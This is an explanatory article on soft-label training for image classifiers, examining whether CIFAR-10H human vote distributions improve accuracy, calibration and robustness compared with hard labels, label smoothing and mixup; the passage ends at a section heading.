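# Does human label uncertainty make image classifiers more robust? The evidence on soft-label training

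## What is human label uncertainty, and how does a classifier learn from it?

Human label uncertainty is the spread of answers people give about what an image shows, together with the doubt each person may feel about their own answer. For example, most people who see a small, blurred photograph of an animal might answer "cat", while some answer "dog" and a few "deer". Dataset makers usually keep only one answer per image, so most image classifiers, which are programs that sort images into a fixed set of classes, learn from single answers.

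Some researchers instead train classifiers on the full spread of human answers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They used CIFAR-10H, which contains about 51 human answers for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. They reported higher accuracy on unfamiliar images, more sensible confidence and more resistance to deliberate attacks. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the human answers themselves, and how much lasts when test images differ from training images.

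### From pixels and votes to probabilities

A neural network classifier passes the pixel values of an image through many layers of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called parameters, and ends with one score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities q, which are all positive and add up to one:

q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 3.8, 1.4 and 0 for cat, dog and deer give probabilities of about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the output closer to a label, which is also a list of probabilities.

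A hard label puts all probability on one class, so if the classes are cat, dog and deer, the hard label "cat" is (1, 0, 0). A soft label spreads probability over several classes. Votes can be turned into a soft label by dividing the number of annotators who chose each class by the total number of annotators, as described in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022). If 50 people label an image and 30 choose cat, 15 dog and 5 deer, the human label distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the majority label is the hard label (1, 0, 0). An image that all 50 people call a cat has the same majority label, so a classifier trained on majority labels cannot tell from these labels that people found the first image harder. The shares are estimates, and with 50 votes the standard error on the 0.6 is about 0.07.

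A majority label can also differ from the dataset's original label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected new labels for part of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the images. They argue that earlier studies confused the benefit of soft labels with the benefit of correcting wrong ones. Training a second classifier on the new majority labels separates the two effects.

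Split votes are common in CIFAR-10H, though most are slight. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found at least one dissenting vote on 6,435 of the 10,000 images. The top two labels tended to be related, such as cat and dog or deer and horse. They measure disagreement by entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is zero for a unanimous vote and largest when every class gets an equal share. They divide it by log K, where K is the number of classes, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10H average is 0.075, roughly what an image would score if two people in 50 dissented and chose the same label. With ten classes, the cat-dog-deer image would score 0.39, so it is far more contested than most.

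### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a single number for how badly a prediction q fits a label p. The usual choice is cross-entropy, here with natural logarithms:

H(p, q) = −Σ_k p_k log q_k

With a hard label only one term survives, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. With a soft label, every class that someone chose contributes in proportion to its share of the vote. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use a standard identity that splits the loss in two:

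H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the votes, so no change to the classifier can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting q when the answers follow p. It cannot be negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this inequality to each ratio q_k / p_k gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ_k (q_k − p_k) ≤ 0, where the sum runs over the classes that received votes. The divergence is zero only when q_k = p_k for every class, so the loss is lowest when the classifier reproduces the label exactly.

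Training moves towards that minimum by small steps against the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each logit. Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy yields H(p, q) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k p_k z_k, because the label's probabilities add up to one. The slope of the first term with respect to z_k is q_k, and the slope of the sum being subtracted is p_k. Hence:

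∂H / ∂z_k = q_k − p_k

Now compare two classifiers on the cat-dog-deer image. Model A is confident that it shows a cat, and model B matches the votes.

| | Model A: (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | Model B: (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, hard label "cat" | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Loss, human label distribution | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Gradient, hard label "cat" | (−0.10, +0.08, +0.02) | (−0.40, +0.30, +0.10) |
| Gradient, human label distribution | (+0.30, −0.22, −0.08) | (0, 0, 0) |

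A has the lower loss under the hard label, but B has the lower loss under the soft label. Of A's soft-label loss of 1.21, 0.90 is the entropy of the votes and 0.31 is KL divergence. Most of the total comes from the 15 people who said dog, which A gives only 8%. For A, a gradient descent step on the hard-label loss raises the cat logit and lowers the dog and deer logits, so a model that is already 90% confident becomes more so. A step on the soft-label loss lowers the cat logit and raises the other two.

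Training on a hard label has no natural stopping point, because softmax never outputs exactly 1 for finite logits. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) links the growing gap between the largest logit and the others to overconfidence and to overfitting, in which a model fits its training images at the expense of new ones.

However, a classifier's prediction for one image also depends on the other training images, since all images share the same parameters. If a training set contains many similar blurred animals, some labelled cat and some dog, the best prediction for the group is a mixture even though every label is hard. Majority voting can remove this variation, because if people split 60/30/10 in the same way on each of those images, all of them would be labelled "cat". Label sampling preserves it by drawing one hard label from the human label distribution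 each time an image comes up in training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that the expected loss under label sampling equals the soft-label cross-entropy. Each draw gives a gradient of q − e_y, where e_y is the hard label for the sampled class, and these gradients average to q − p. The individual steps are noisier than in soft-label training, especially on images people disagree on.

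*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) measured how much is lost when CIFAR-10H is reduced to majority labels. An ideal predictor given only each image's majority class was as accurate as one given the full human distribution, but its KL divergence from the human answers was 0.095 nats higher (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). That gap is about a third of model A's divergence in the example, but it is an average over images that are mostly much easier than the one in the example.

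### Soft labels that need no extra votes

Label smoothing takes a fixed share ε of the probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all K classes. The correct class gets 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K, so with ten classes and ε = 0.1, the label for any cat image is 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class. This gives the logits a finite target and restrains overconfidence. However, a sharp image of a cat gets the same label as a blurred one, and truck gets the same probability as dog. Using text data, Kohli (2026) makes the general point in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that a model cannot learn which items are ambiguous from labels that make every item equally ambiguous.

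Mixup, introduced in *mixup* (2017), blends two training images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 truck. This is meant to make predictions change smoothly between training examples. Peterson and colleagues observe that these soft labels reflect the mixing proportion, which is a poor guide to how alike two classes look to people.

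Training on distributions of human labels builds on two older lines of work. *Label Distribution Learning* (Geng, 2014) set out a general framework in which each label has a degree to which it describes the item, such as the amounts of sadness and fear in one facial expression. Geng stresses that this degree is not the probability that the label is correct. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed a form of knowledge distillation that trains a small network on the output probabilities of a larger one, because even tiny probabilities on wrong classes carry information. For example, a BMW is much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

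### Why people disagree

The same 60/30/10 vote can have different causes, and whether a classifier should copy it depends partly on the cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement with error. Its basic model divides the error into effects of the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and momentary lapses, such as those due to tiredness or distraction.

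Some label uncertainty comes from the image itself. Blur, low resolution and hidden parts leave even a careful viewer with several plausible answers, and *Perceptual Quality-based Model Training under Annotator Label Uncertainty* (2024) attributes disagreement over image labels to such difficulty of perception. The case for soft labels is good here, because a classifier can learn to associate blur in the pixels with divided votes and apply that association to new images.

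Overlapping categories cause disagreement even when the picture is clear. LabelMe, a set of outdoor photographs, has separate classes for "street", "tall building" and "inside city", although a city street can have tall buildings on it. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) shows the resulting confusion. Annotators can choose different labels without any of them being wrong, so *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all be right. A human label distribution also depends partly on how researchers design the labeling task. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators who judged one proposed label at a time often accepted several for a single object. Their confusion fell significantly when they had to choose among the labels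 side by side.

Careless annotators spread votes across classes for reasons unrelated to the image. If a fraction ε of the votes on a clear cat photograph comes from people who click at random among K classes, the expected label is 1 − ε + ε/K for cat and ε/K for each other class, which is the same label that label smoothing produces. Some of the softness in human labels may therefore affect a classifier just as label smoothing does, which makes it harder to attribute any benefit to human perception. Annotators who lack the knowledge to tell two classes apart distort labels differently, because their errors are concentrated on particular classes.

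An individual annotator's doubt can be entirely absent from the votes. In an example from Collins and colleagues, every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. They all vote for the likelier class, so the human label distribution is a hard label. Pavlovic and colleagues measured this kind of doubt by letting people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. About 14% of annotators were unsure of at least one digit for an average MNIST image, compared with 42% for a set of artificially ambiguous digits.

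Singh and colleagues argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. This argument is persuasive when the disagreement comes from blurred images or overlapping classes, but it fails when the disagreement comes from random clicks. Peterson and colleagues base their case on the assumption that human answers approximate the natural distribution of categories given an image better than a single class does. That seems plausible for tiny photographs, but vote counts alone cannot confirm it because they do not record why annotators chose each label.

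### What "robust" means

Researchers use "robust" for several properties, and a classifier can have one without the others. One is accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on sunny scenes that performs poorly in rain. A classifier that is more accurate on unshifted images is often more accurate on shifted ones too, so some researchers look for effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on unshifted images predicts. Another property is out-of-distribution detection, the ability to recognise that an image belongs to none of the training classes.

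Resistance to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a classifier get them wrong, is a separate kind of robustness. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) distinguishes such attacks from changes without malicious intent, like sensor noise or weather, but notes that distribution shift can occur in both settings. Collins and colleagues measure robustness by the loss after an attack with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

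Singh and colleagues use "improved robustness" even more loosely, to mean that soft-label models train for longer before the loss on held-out data starts to rise. This is slower overfitting, and it is little evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar images, since the held-out data come from the same dataset.

The remaining sense is sensible confidence. A classifier has good calibration if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main yardstick. The computation sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

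ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, and n is the total number of predictions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some modern network families are both accurate and well calibrated. For images that annotators disagree on, this measure of calibration depends on which answer counts as correct.

A classifier's confidence can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Halving model A's logits, from (3.8, 1.4, 0) to (1.9, 0.7, 0), changes its probabilities to about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The model still predicts "cat", but its loss against the human label distribution drops from 1.21 to 0.92, close to the minimum of 0.90, even though the change used no human votes. On an image that everyone calls a cat, the same change would raise the loss from 0.11 to 0.37. Softer predictions therefore lower the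 loss where a classifier is often wrong or people disagree, and raise it where the answer is clear. A lower cross-entropy on shifted or attacked images may reflect only this softening, so accuracy results are also needed to show that the classifier recognises more of them.

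## What did the first large experiment find?

Peterson and colleagues presented their experiment at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2019. They collected human labels, then trained eight types of neural network on the resulting label distributions. They compared the accuracy and cross-entropy of these networks with those of the same types of network trained on CIFAR-10's hard labels.

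### Collecting half a million answers

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its original labels came from search terms that people then checked against the pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) report in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that the dataset's makers started with 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), each student who worked on the labels received one class, looked through the pictures found under that search term and rejected those that did not belong. The researchers then checked the remaining pictures.

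Peterson and colleagues instead started with the pictures and asked people to label them. They used CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images so that they could also compare people with classifiers trained in the usual way on the other 50,000. They argue that small photographs suit this purpose because people rarely mislabel sharp photographs of clearly separate classes, so a modest number of answers would reveal little.

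*Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) describes the procedure in more detail. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw one image at a time, enlarged to 160 pixels square and surrounded by the ten class names. They clicked a name as quickly and accurately as they could, with no time limit. The positions of the names varied between participants so that a habit of clicking in one place would not favour one class. Everyone first practised on three blocks of 20 images from CIFAR-10's training set and had to repeat any block on which they scored below 75%.

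Each participant then labelled 200 images, 20 from each class, which took 15 minutes on average and paid $1.50. An obvious picture appeared after every 20 images as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the answers of 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. Peterson and colleagues report 2,571 participants, while the later paper reports 2,570. The first figure fits the data, because excluding 14 people leaves 2,557, and their 200 answers each add up to exactly 511,400 judgments. Each image received 47 to 63 answers.

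The practice and the checks affected how much disagreement the data contained. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports that about 5% of individual answers in CIFAR-10H are wrong, compared with about 18% in CIFAR-10N, a set of new labels for CIFAR-10's training images. The CIFAR-10N workers had a time limit and no minimum accuracy to meet, so haste or carelessness probably explains part of the gap.

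Annotators usually agree on the images in CIFAR-10H. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) reports that the most popular label receives 95.44% of the votes on average. Battleday and colleagues grouped the images by entropy and found about 8,800 in the lowest range, 1,000 in the middle and 200 in the highest. Peterson and colleagues report that about 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty. For the other 70%, the human label distribution is close to a hard label.

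### The argument for human answers

Peterson and colleagues justify training on these distributions with an argument about what training is for. Ordinary training minimises the total loss on the labelled images, Σ_i L(f, x_i, y_i), where f is the classifier, x_i an image and y_i its label. The real aim, however, is a low loss on future images from the same source. Averaged over m such images, the expected loss is:

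(1/m) Σ_j Σ_c p(c | x_j) · L(f, x_j, c)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c. Training on only the most popular label for each image treats p(c | x) as zero for every other class, which introduces a bias if the true probabilities are more spread out. Peterson and colleagues therefore replace the unknown p(c | x) with the human label distribution. When the loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability, the inner sum becomes the cross-entropy between the human label distribution and the prediction, which is what soft-label training minimises.

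The formula for the expected loss is correct whatever the true probabilities are, but substituting human answers for them helps only if those answers lie closer to p(c | x) than a single label does. In the earlier example, people split 60/30/10 between cat, dog and deer on a blurred photograph. If the true probabilities are also (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the votes match them exactly, while the majority label (1, 0, 0) is off by a squared distance of 0.26. But if the pixels contain signs of a cat that people overlook, the true probabilities might be (0.9, 0.1, 0). The majority label would then be off by only 0.02 and the votes by 0.14, so the hard label would be the better estimate.

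People sometimes misread these images. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* shows a CIFAR-10H photograph of a black cat's face that many participants took for the horns of a deer. Battleday and colleagues report that accuracy per image ranged from 0% to 100%, so for at least one image nobody chose the original label. If the original label is right in such a case, training on the votes pulls the classifier away from the correct answer.

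One could instead define p(c | x) as the chance that a person would answer c. Human votes would then be the right standard by definition, and "deer" would be a good answer for the cat's face. But Peterson and colleagues measure accuracy against the datasets' own labels, which would be the wrong standard under this definition. Their argument therefore depends on human perception being a good guide to what the photographs show, and they call people a "gold standard" for estimating p(c | x).

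The objection to hard labels also applies most strongly to labels chosen by majority vote. An original CIFAR-10 label depends partly on the search term used to find the photograph, so similar blurred photographs can have different labels. This preserves some of the mixture of labels that a majority vote would remove. The students and researchers who built CIFAR-10 removed unclear pictures, which weakened this effect.

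The expected loss in the argument covers only images from the same source as the training images, so the formula does not apply under distribution shift, when test images come from elsewhere. Yet Peterson and colleagues predicted that human labels would help more as test images moved further from the training images. This prediction assumes that the resemblances between classes revealed by people's errors also hold for unfamiliar images. They suggest, for instance, that a network which confuses dogs with cats may generalise better than one which confuses dogs with trucks. The assumption is plausible but needs an experimental test.

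### Training from scratch

Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks, which are image classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The eight were VGG, ResNet, ResNet preact (a ResNet variant), Wide ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet, PyramidNet and Shake-Shake. They trained two versions of each from random parameters, one on the human label distributions of the CIFAR-10H images and a control on the original hard labels.

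The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 10,000 images into ten parts and trained ten copies of each network, leaving out a different part each time. Each copy learned from 9,000 images, and the researchers averaged the ten results. Averaging makes the numbers more stable, but the ten copies are not independent repetitions, since any two share 8,000 training images.

Training lasted at most 150 passes through the images. The researchers tried four learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and found that 0.1 worked best in every case. For the other settings, they used the defaults in a public code repository.

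Because the networks learned from CIFAR-10's test images, the usual roles of the two parts had to be swapped, and the 50,000 training images became the nearest test set. The others lay progressively further away:

- **CIFAR-10.1** contains 2,000 newer images that Recht and colleagues gathered from the same collection of 80 million pictures. One researcher selected pictures under the original instructions, another removed unclear ones, and a random draw matched the mix of search terms in CIFAR-10. Peterson and colleagues used two versions that overlap by 90%.
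- **CINIC-10** supplied 210,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web images with much finer classes. They show the same ten kinds of object but come from a different source.
- **ImageNet-Far**, which Peterson and colleagues assembled themselves, stretches the classes. Ibexes and gazelles count as deer, for example, and zebras count as horses.

Some images in ImageNet-Far don't strictly belong to any of the ten available classes, so the "correct" answer is the class the researchers judged nearest, such as deer for a gazelle.

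### Accuracy and cross-entropy

Soft-label training gave higher accuracy and lower cross-entropy for every network on every test set. The averages over the eight networks at the two ends of the range were:

| Test images | Measure | Original hard labels | Human label distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | Accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
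| ImageNet-Far | Cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

A gain of one percentage point on CIFAR-10 is 500 more correct answers out of 50,000, far more than the choice of test images would produce by chance. The gain also appeared across eight networks, so it is unlikely to depend on one design. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, too few to add much precision. Recht and colleagues calculate that a measured accuracy of 90% on a test set of that size is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 88.6% to 91.3%.

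Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the benefit grew with distance from the training images. *Human uncertainty improves object classification* (Peterson, Battleday and Griffiths, 2019), a short early report, makes the same claim. The gain in accuracy doubled from one percentage point to two. But the networks made far more errors on ImageNet-Far, so the gain shrank as a share of errors, from about 6% on CIFAR-10 to about 4% on ImageNet-Far. Whether the larger gain in points shows robustness therefore depends on how much improvement on distant images one would expect from a classifier that is slightly better on ordinary images.

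The improvement in cross-entropy looks much larger, at 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. Cross-entropy here depends on the probability the model gives to the dataset's own label. On CIFAR-10 the loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability rose from 0.50 to 0.61. On ImageNet-Far it rose from about 0.06 to 0.17.

The starting value of 2.9 explains much of this rise. A classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of log 10, or 2.3. The hard-label networks did worse even though they were right about half the time, so they must have been very confident in many wrong answers.

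A simple calculation shows how much could come from removing that overconfidence. Take a classifier that is right on 49.4% of the images, like the hard-label networks, but always gives its first choice a probability of 0.494 and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Its loss would be:

−0.494 · log(0.494) − 0.506 · log(0.506 / 9) ≈ 1.8

This equals the soft-label result without any human votes or additional correct answers. It is only a reference point, because nobody would know the right confidence in advance. On CIFAR-10 the same method gives 0.81, which is worse than either kind of network, so the networks' varying confidence carried useful information there. But the large fall in cross-entropy on ImageNet-Far is weak evidence that human labels helped the networks recognise more images. The two-point accuracy gain is better evidence.

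### Second choices and confidence

Peterson and colleagues also introduced second-best accuracy, which measures how often a classifier's second choice matches the second most common human answer. On the 1,000 images left out of each training run, soft-label networks scored about 5% higher on average. This suggests that the networks learned a pattern of human confusion, such as which animals look like dogs, that carries over to new images.

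The measure is noisy, however. More than a third of the images received unanimous votes and so have no second choice. On many others, the measure depends on very few votes. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that more than three-quarters of the images had two or fewer dissenters. The test also favours networks trained on human second choices, so a higher score does not imply better classification.

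Hard-label training does not reliably produce human-like uncertainty. Singh and Pakrashi took eight already trained networks and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on CIFAR-10's original labels. All eight chose the same class on 83.5% of the test images, far more than the share on which people were unanimous. Part of this difference arises because eight voters agree more easily than fifty. If the top label gets 95.44% of votes on average, eight randomly chosen people would all choose it on at least 63% of images. Singh and Pakrashi also made a comparison that avoids this problem, the rank correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's disagreement. Across CIFAR-10H and a set of facial expressions, it was only 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order.

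In Peterson and colleagues' experiment, soft-label networks were much less confident than the controls when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. This difference is useful for deciding when to distrust a classifier.

Yet general softening can have a similar effect. In a two-class example, halving the logits lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.97 and a confidence of 0.80 to 0.67. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so shrinking all the logits by the same factor can reduce confidence more on errors than on correct answers.

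### Small training sets and a mismatched control

The networks in this experiment were less accurate than networks of the same designs usually are. Recht and colleagues tested the same eight types after normal training on 50,000 images and found accuracies from 93.0% to 97.1% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 95.2%. The hard-label networks trained on 9,000 images made more than three times as many errors. Even on the newer images of CIFAR-10.1, the normally trained networks averaged 88.4%, higher than the soft-label networks achieved on CIFAR-10.

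This matters because small training sets encourage overfitting, and labels that restrain confidence may help most when overfitting is severe. With 50,000 training images, the one-point gain might shrink or disappear. Peterson and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment by fine-tuning fully trained networks on human labels, but they compared cross-entropy and reported only that accuracy did not fall. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* cites the low accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10's test images as a reason to collect new labels for the larger training set instead.

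Another problem is that the control used CIFAR-10's original labels, not the majority of the new votes, so part of the gain could come from corrected labels rather than from label uncertainty. Pavlovic and colleagues see the same confusion in earlier studies.

Few of the original labels needed correcting. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* found that the majority label matched the original on 99.2% of its CIFAR-10H training images. Correcting the other 0.8% could still matter when the gain is only one point. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, a standard network trained on 50,000 images fell from 92.9% to 87.8% accuracy when 9% of its labels were wrong. If the harm is proportional to the share of wrong labels, correcting 0.8% of them would add a little under half a point. This is a rough upper estimate because some of the disputed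 original labels are right, as may be the case for the cat's face.

Later experiments included the missing control, training on majority labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a ResNet from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images, ten times with different random seeds. Accuracy was 85.7% with majority labels and 86.9% with human label distributions. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, assuming the two sets of runs are independent. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* reports a larger gap, 69.5% with majority labels and 72.1% with soft labels, but the soft-label result varied by 2.7 points between runs. Together, these results make it unlikely that corrected labels explain the whole gain.

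Neither this control nor the original one separates the effect of human information from the effect of soft labels in general. The average human label puts about 95% of its probability on the most popular class, almost the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.05 puts on the correct class. A network trained on only 9,000 images might therefore gain a similar amount from softened labels that contain no information about human perception.

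## Is it the human information that helps, or any softening of the labels?

Human label distributions differ from hard labels in three ways. They contain information about individual images, such as how closely a particular cat resembles a dog. They are softer, which restrains overconfidence regardless of which classes received the votes. They also sometimes favour a different class from the dataset's original label, which can correct mistakes. Each difference could explain some of the gains in the first experiment. Paying for dozens of answers per image would be justified only if the information about individual images helps, because label smoothing is free and correcting a label takes only enough votes to settle on one class.

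Different comparisons separate the explanations:

| Explanations to separate | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Human information and softening | Human label distributions against equally soft labels that are the same for every image of a class |
| Human information and label correction | Human label distributions against majority labels |
| Softening and label correction | Smoothed original labels against majority labels |

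Human label distributions are softer than majority labels, and they also contain more information about how people classify images. To show that this extra information helps, an experiment needs to compare human labels with both majority labels and equally soft labels that lack it. The information can be about a whole class or a single image. Averaging votes over all cat pictures is enough to show that people often confuse cats with dogs, but finding out whether a particular cat picture is confusing requires the votes on that picture.

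### Fine-tuning on five kinds of labels

Peterson and colleagues designed their fine-tuning experiment to find out whether soft labels in general would do as well as human ones. They first trained their eight types of network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the original labels. They then fine-tuned these networks on the CIFAR-10H images, again in ten folds of 9,000 images, and changed only the labels:

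- **Original hard labels** served as the control.
- **Mixup** used the original labels, with a blending strength chosen separately for each type of network.
- **Class-level labels** came from adding up the human label distributions of all images in a class and rescaling the result. This produced just ten soft labels, one for each class.
- **Per-image labels** were the human label distributions themselves.
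- **Label sampling** drew hard labels from the same distributions.

The table below averages the cross-entropy that Peterson and colleagues report across the eight types of network. Lower values are better. The first two columns use CIFAR-10H images left out of fine-tuning, and the third uses CIFAR-10.1 v4.

| Labels in fine-tuning | Loss against human votes | Loss against original labels | Loss on CIFAR-10.1 |
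|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.531 | 0.140 | 0.465 |
| Mixup | 0.448 | 0.138 | 0.425 |
| Class-level labels | 0.386 | 0.178 | 0.404 |
| Per-image labels | 0.308 | 0.159 | 0.395 |
| Label sampling | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.379 |

Training on per-image labels made all eight types of network better at predicting human votes than training with mixup or class-level labels did. Since the test images were new to the networks, fine-tuning must have taught them something general about which pictures people find confusing. The advantage over class-level labels is especially informative because both kinds of label come from the same votes. Part of that advantage could still come from label correction, since a class-level label follows the image's original class even when most people chose another.

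Peterson and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from matching human uncertainty, not just from using soft labels. The results on CIFAR-10.1 provide much weaker support for this. Replacing hard labels with per-image soft labels lowered the average loss by 0.070, while class-level soft labels lowered it by 0.061. Class-level labels beat per-image labels on ResNet preact and PyramidNet, and mixup beat per-image labels on ResNet and ResNet preact.

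On CIFAR-10.1, per-image and class-level labels also differ in loss by only 0.009, less than the 0.016 between per-image labels and label sampling. Those last two methods use the same votes and have the same expected loss, so how the votes were used in training mattered more here than whether they described individual images. Label sampling beat class-level labels by 0.025, which favours per-image information, but a fair comparison would also sample from the class-level labels, which Peterson and colleagues did not do. They also give no error ranges for these losses, and CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images.

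Another result points towards softening as the explanation. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, training on per-image labels gave a higher loss against the original labels than training on hard labels did for seven of the eight types of network, and the same loss for ResNet. General softening would also raise the loss on these easy images while lowering it on a harder set such as CIFAR-10.1.

The experiment had no control that could rule this out. It did not include label smoothing or majority labels. Its only soft alternative without human votes was mixup, which changes the images as well as the labels. Peterson and colleagues also did not try temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by one fitted number.

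*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tests such an adjustment on CIFAR-10H, using a ResNet-50 that is 97.3% accurate and a vision transformer that is 98.1% accurate. A form of temperature scaling that used only the winning label for each image, not the vote shares, cut ECE from 4.29% to 1.57% for the ResNet and from 4.48% to 2.37% for the transformer. A lower ECE after training on human votes is therefore weak evidence that the network needed the votes.

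As a stand-in for knowledge distillation, Peterson and colleagues averaged the predictions of their eight networks before any fine-tuning. This ensemble had a loss of 0.41 against human votes, while its members' losses ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. Networks fine-tuned on per-image labels had even lower losses, from 0.26 to 0.35, and they inferred that networks cannot substitute for human supervision. But the fine-tuned networks had also learned from 9,000 extra images that the ensemble had not. More importantly, Peterson and colleagues never trained a network on the ensemble's predictions, so the experiment does not show how well distillation would have worked as a source of soft labels.

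### Random, uniform and smoothed labels

Collins and colleagues added control labels with no human votes on which classes an image resembles. They trained three types of network from scratch on 7,000 CIFAR-10H images, five times each. Only 900 of the labels differed between conditions, and the other 6,100 were always the original hard labels. The options for the 900 included hard labels, random labels, uniform labels and human label distributions.

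On 3,000 held-out images, the calibration error was 0.277 with hard labels, 0.226 with random labels, 0.203 with uniform labels and 0.201 with human labels from CIFAR-10H. This measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging. Uniform labels gave nearly all of the improvement over hard labels that human labels did. The remaining difference of 0.002 is negligible, since the 95% intervals are about ±0.02 for uniform labels and ±0.01 for human labels.

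Cross-entropy against the human votes fell from 2.03 with hard labels to 1.77 with random labels, 1.60 with uniform labels and 1.33 with human labels. Uniform labels gave about 60% of the improvement that human labels gave, and the intervals for the two do not overlap. So the human vote shares improved the networks' full list of probabilities, even though they hardly affected how well confidence matched accuracy.

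Collins and colleagues do not explain how they constructed the random and uniform labels, so it is hard to say what the uniform labels test. If a uniform label gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, it contains no information about what the picture shows. Human labels would then have an extra advantage in cross-entropy because they usually identify the right class. If it instead keeps most of the probability on the correct class and spreads the rest evenly, it is a form of label smoothing, and the comparison is a fairer test of whether the human information helps.

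On either reading, the uniform labels still contained some human information, because Collins and colleagues had selected most of the 900 images for the disagreement they caused among people. Softening only these images' labels trains a network to be less confident about similar images. The calibration result therefore suggests that the exact vote shares add little once the contested images have soft labels. It does not imply that softening every label equally would work as well.

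Collins and colleagues tested ordinary label smoothing separately, with ε = 0.05. It gave lower calibration error than CIFAR-10H votes sampled one at a time (0.175 versus 0.194) but higher cross-entropy (1.37 versus 1.29). The 95% intervals for smoothing, about 0.125 to 0.225 for calibration error and 1.18 to 1.56 for cross-entropy, both include the result for human votes. Collins and colleagues argue that human labels still contribute something useful, since smoothing doesn't reflect which classes look alike. Human labels do contain that information, but these results are too imprecise to show that it made the networks better, and they don't include accuracy.

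### A comparison over ten seeds

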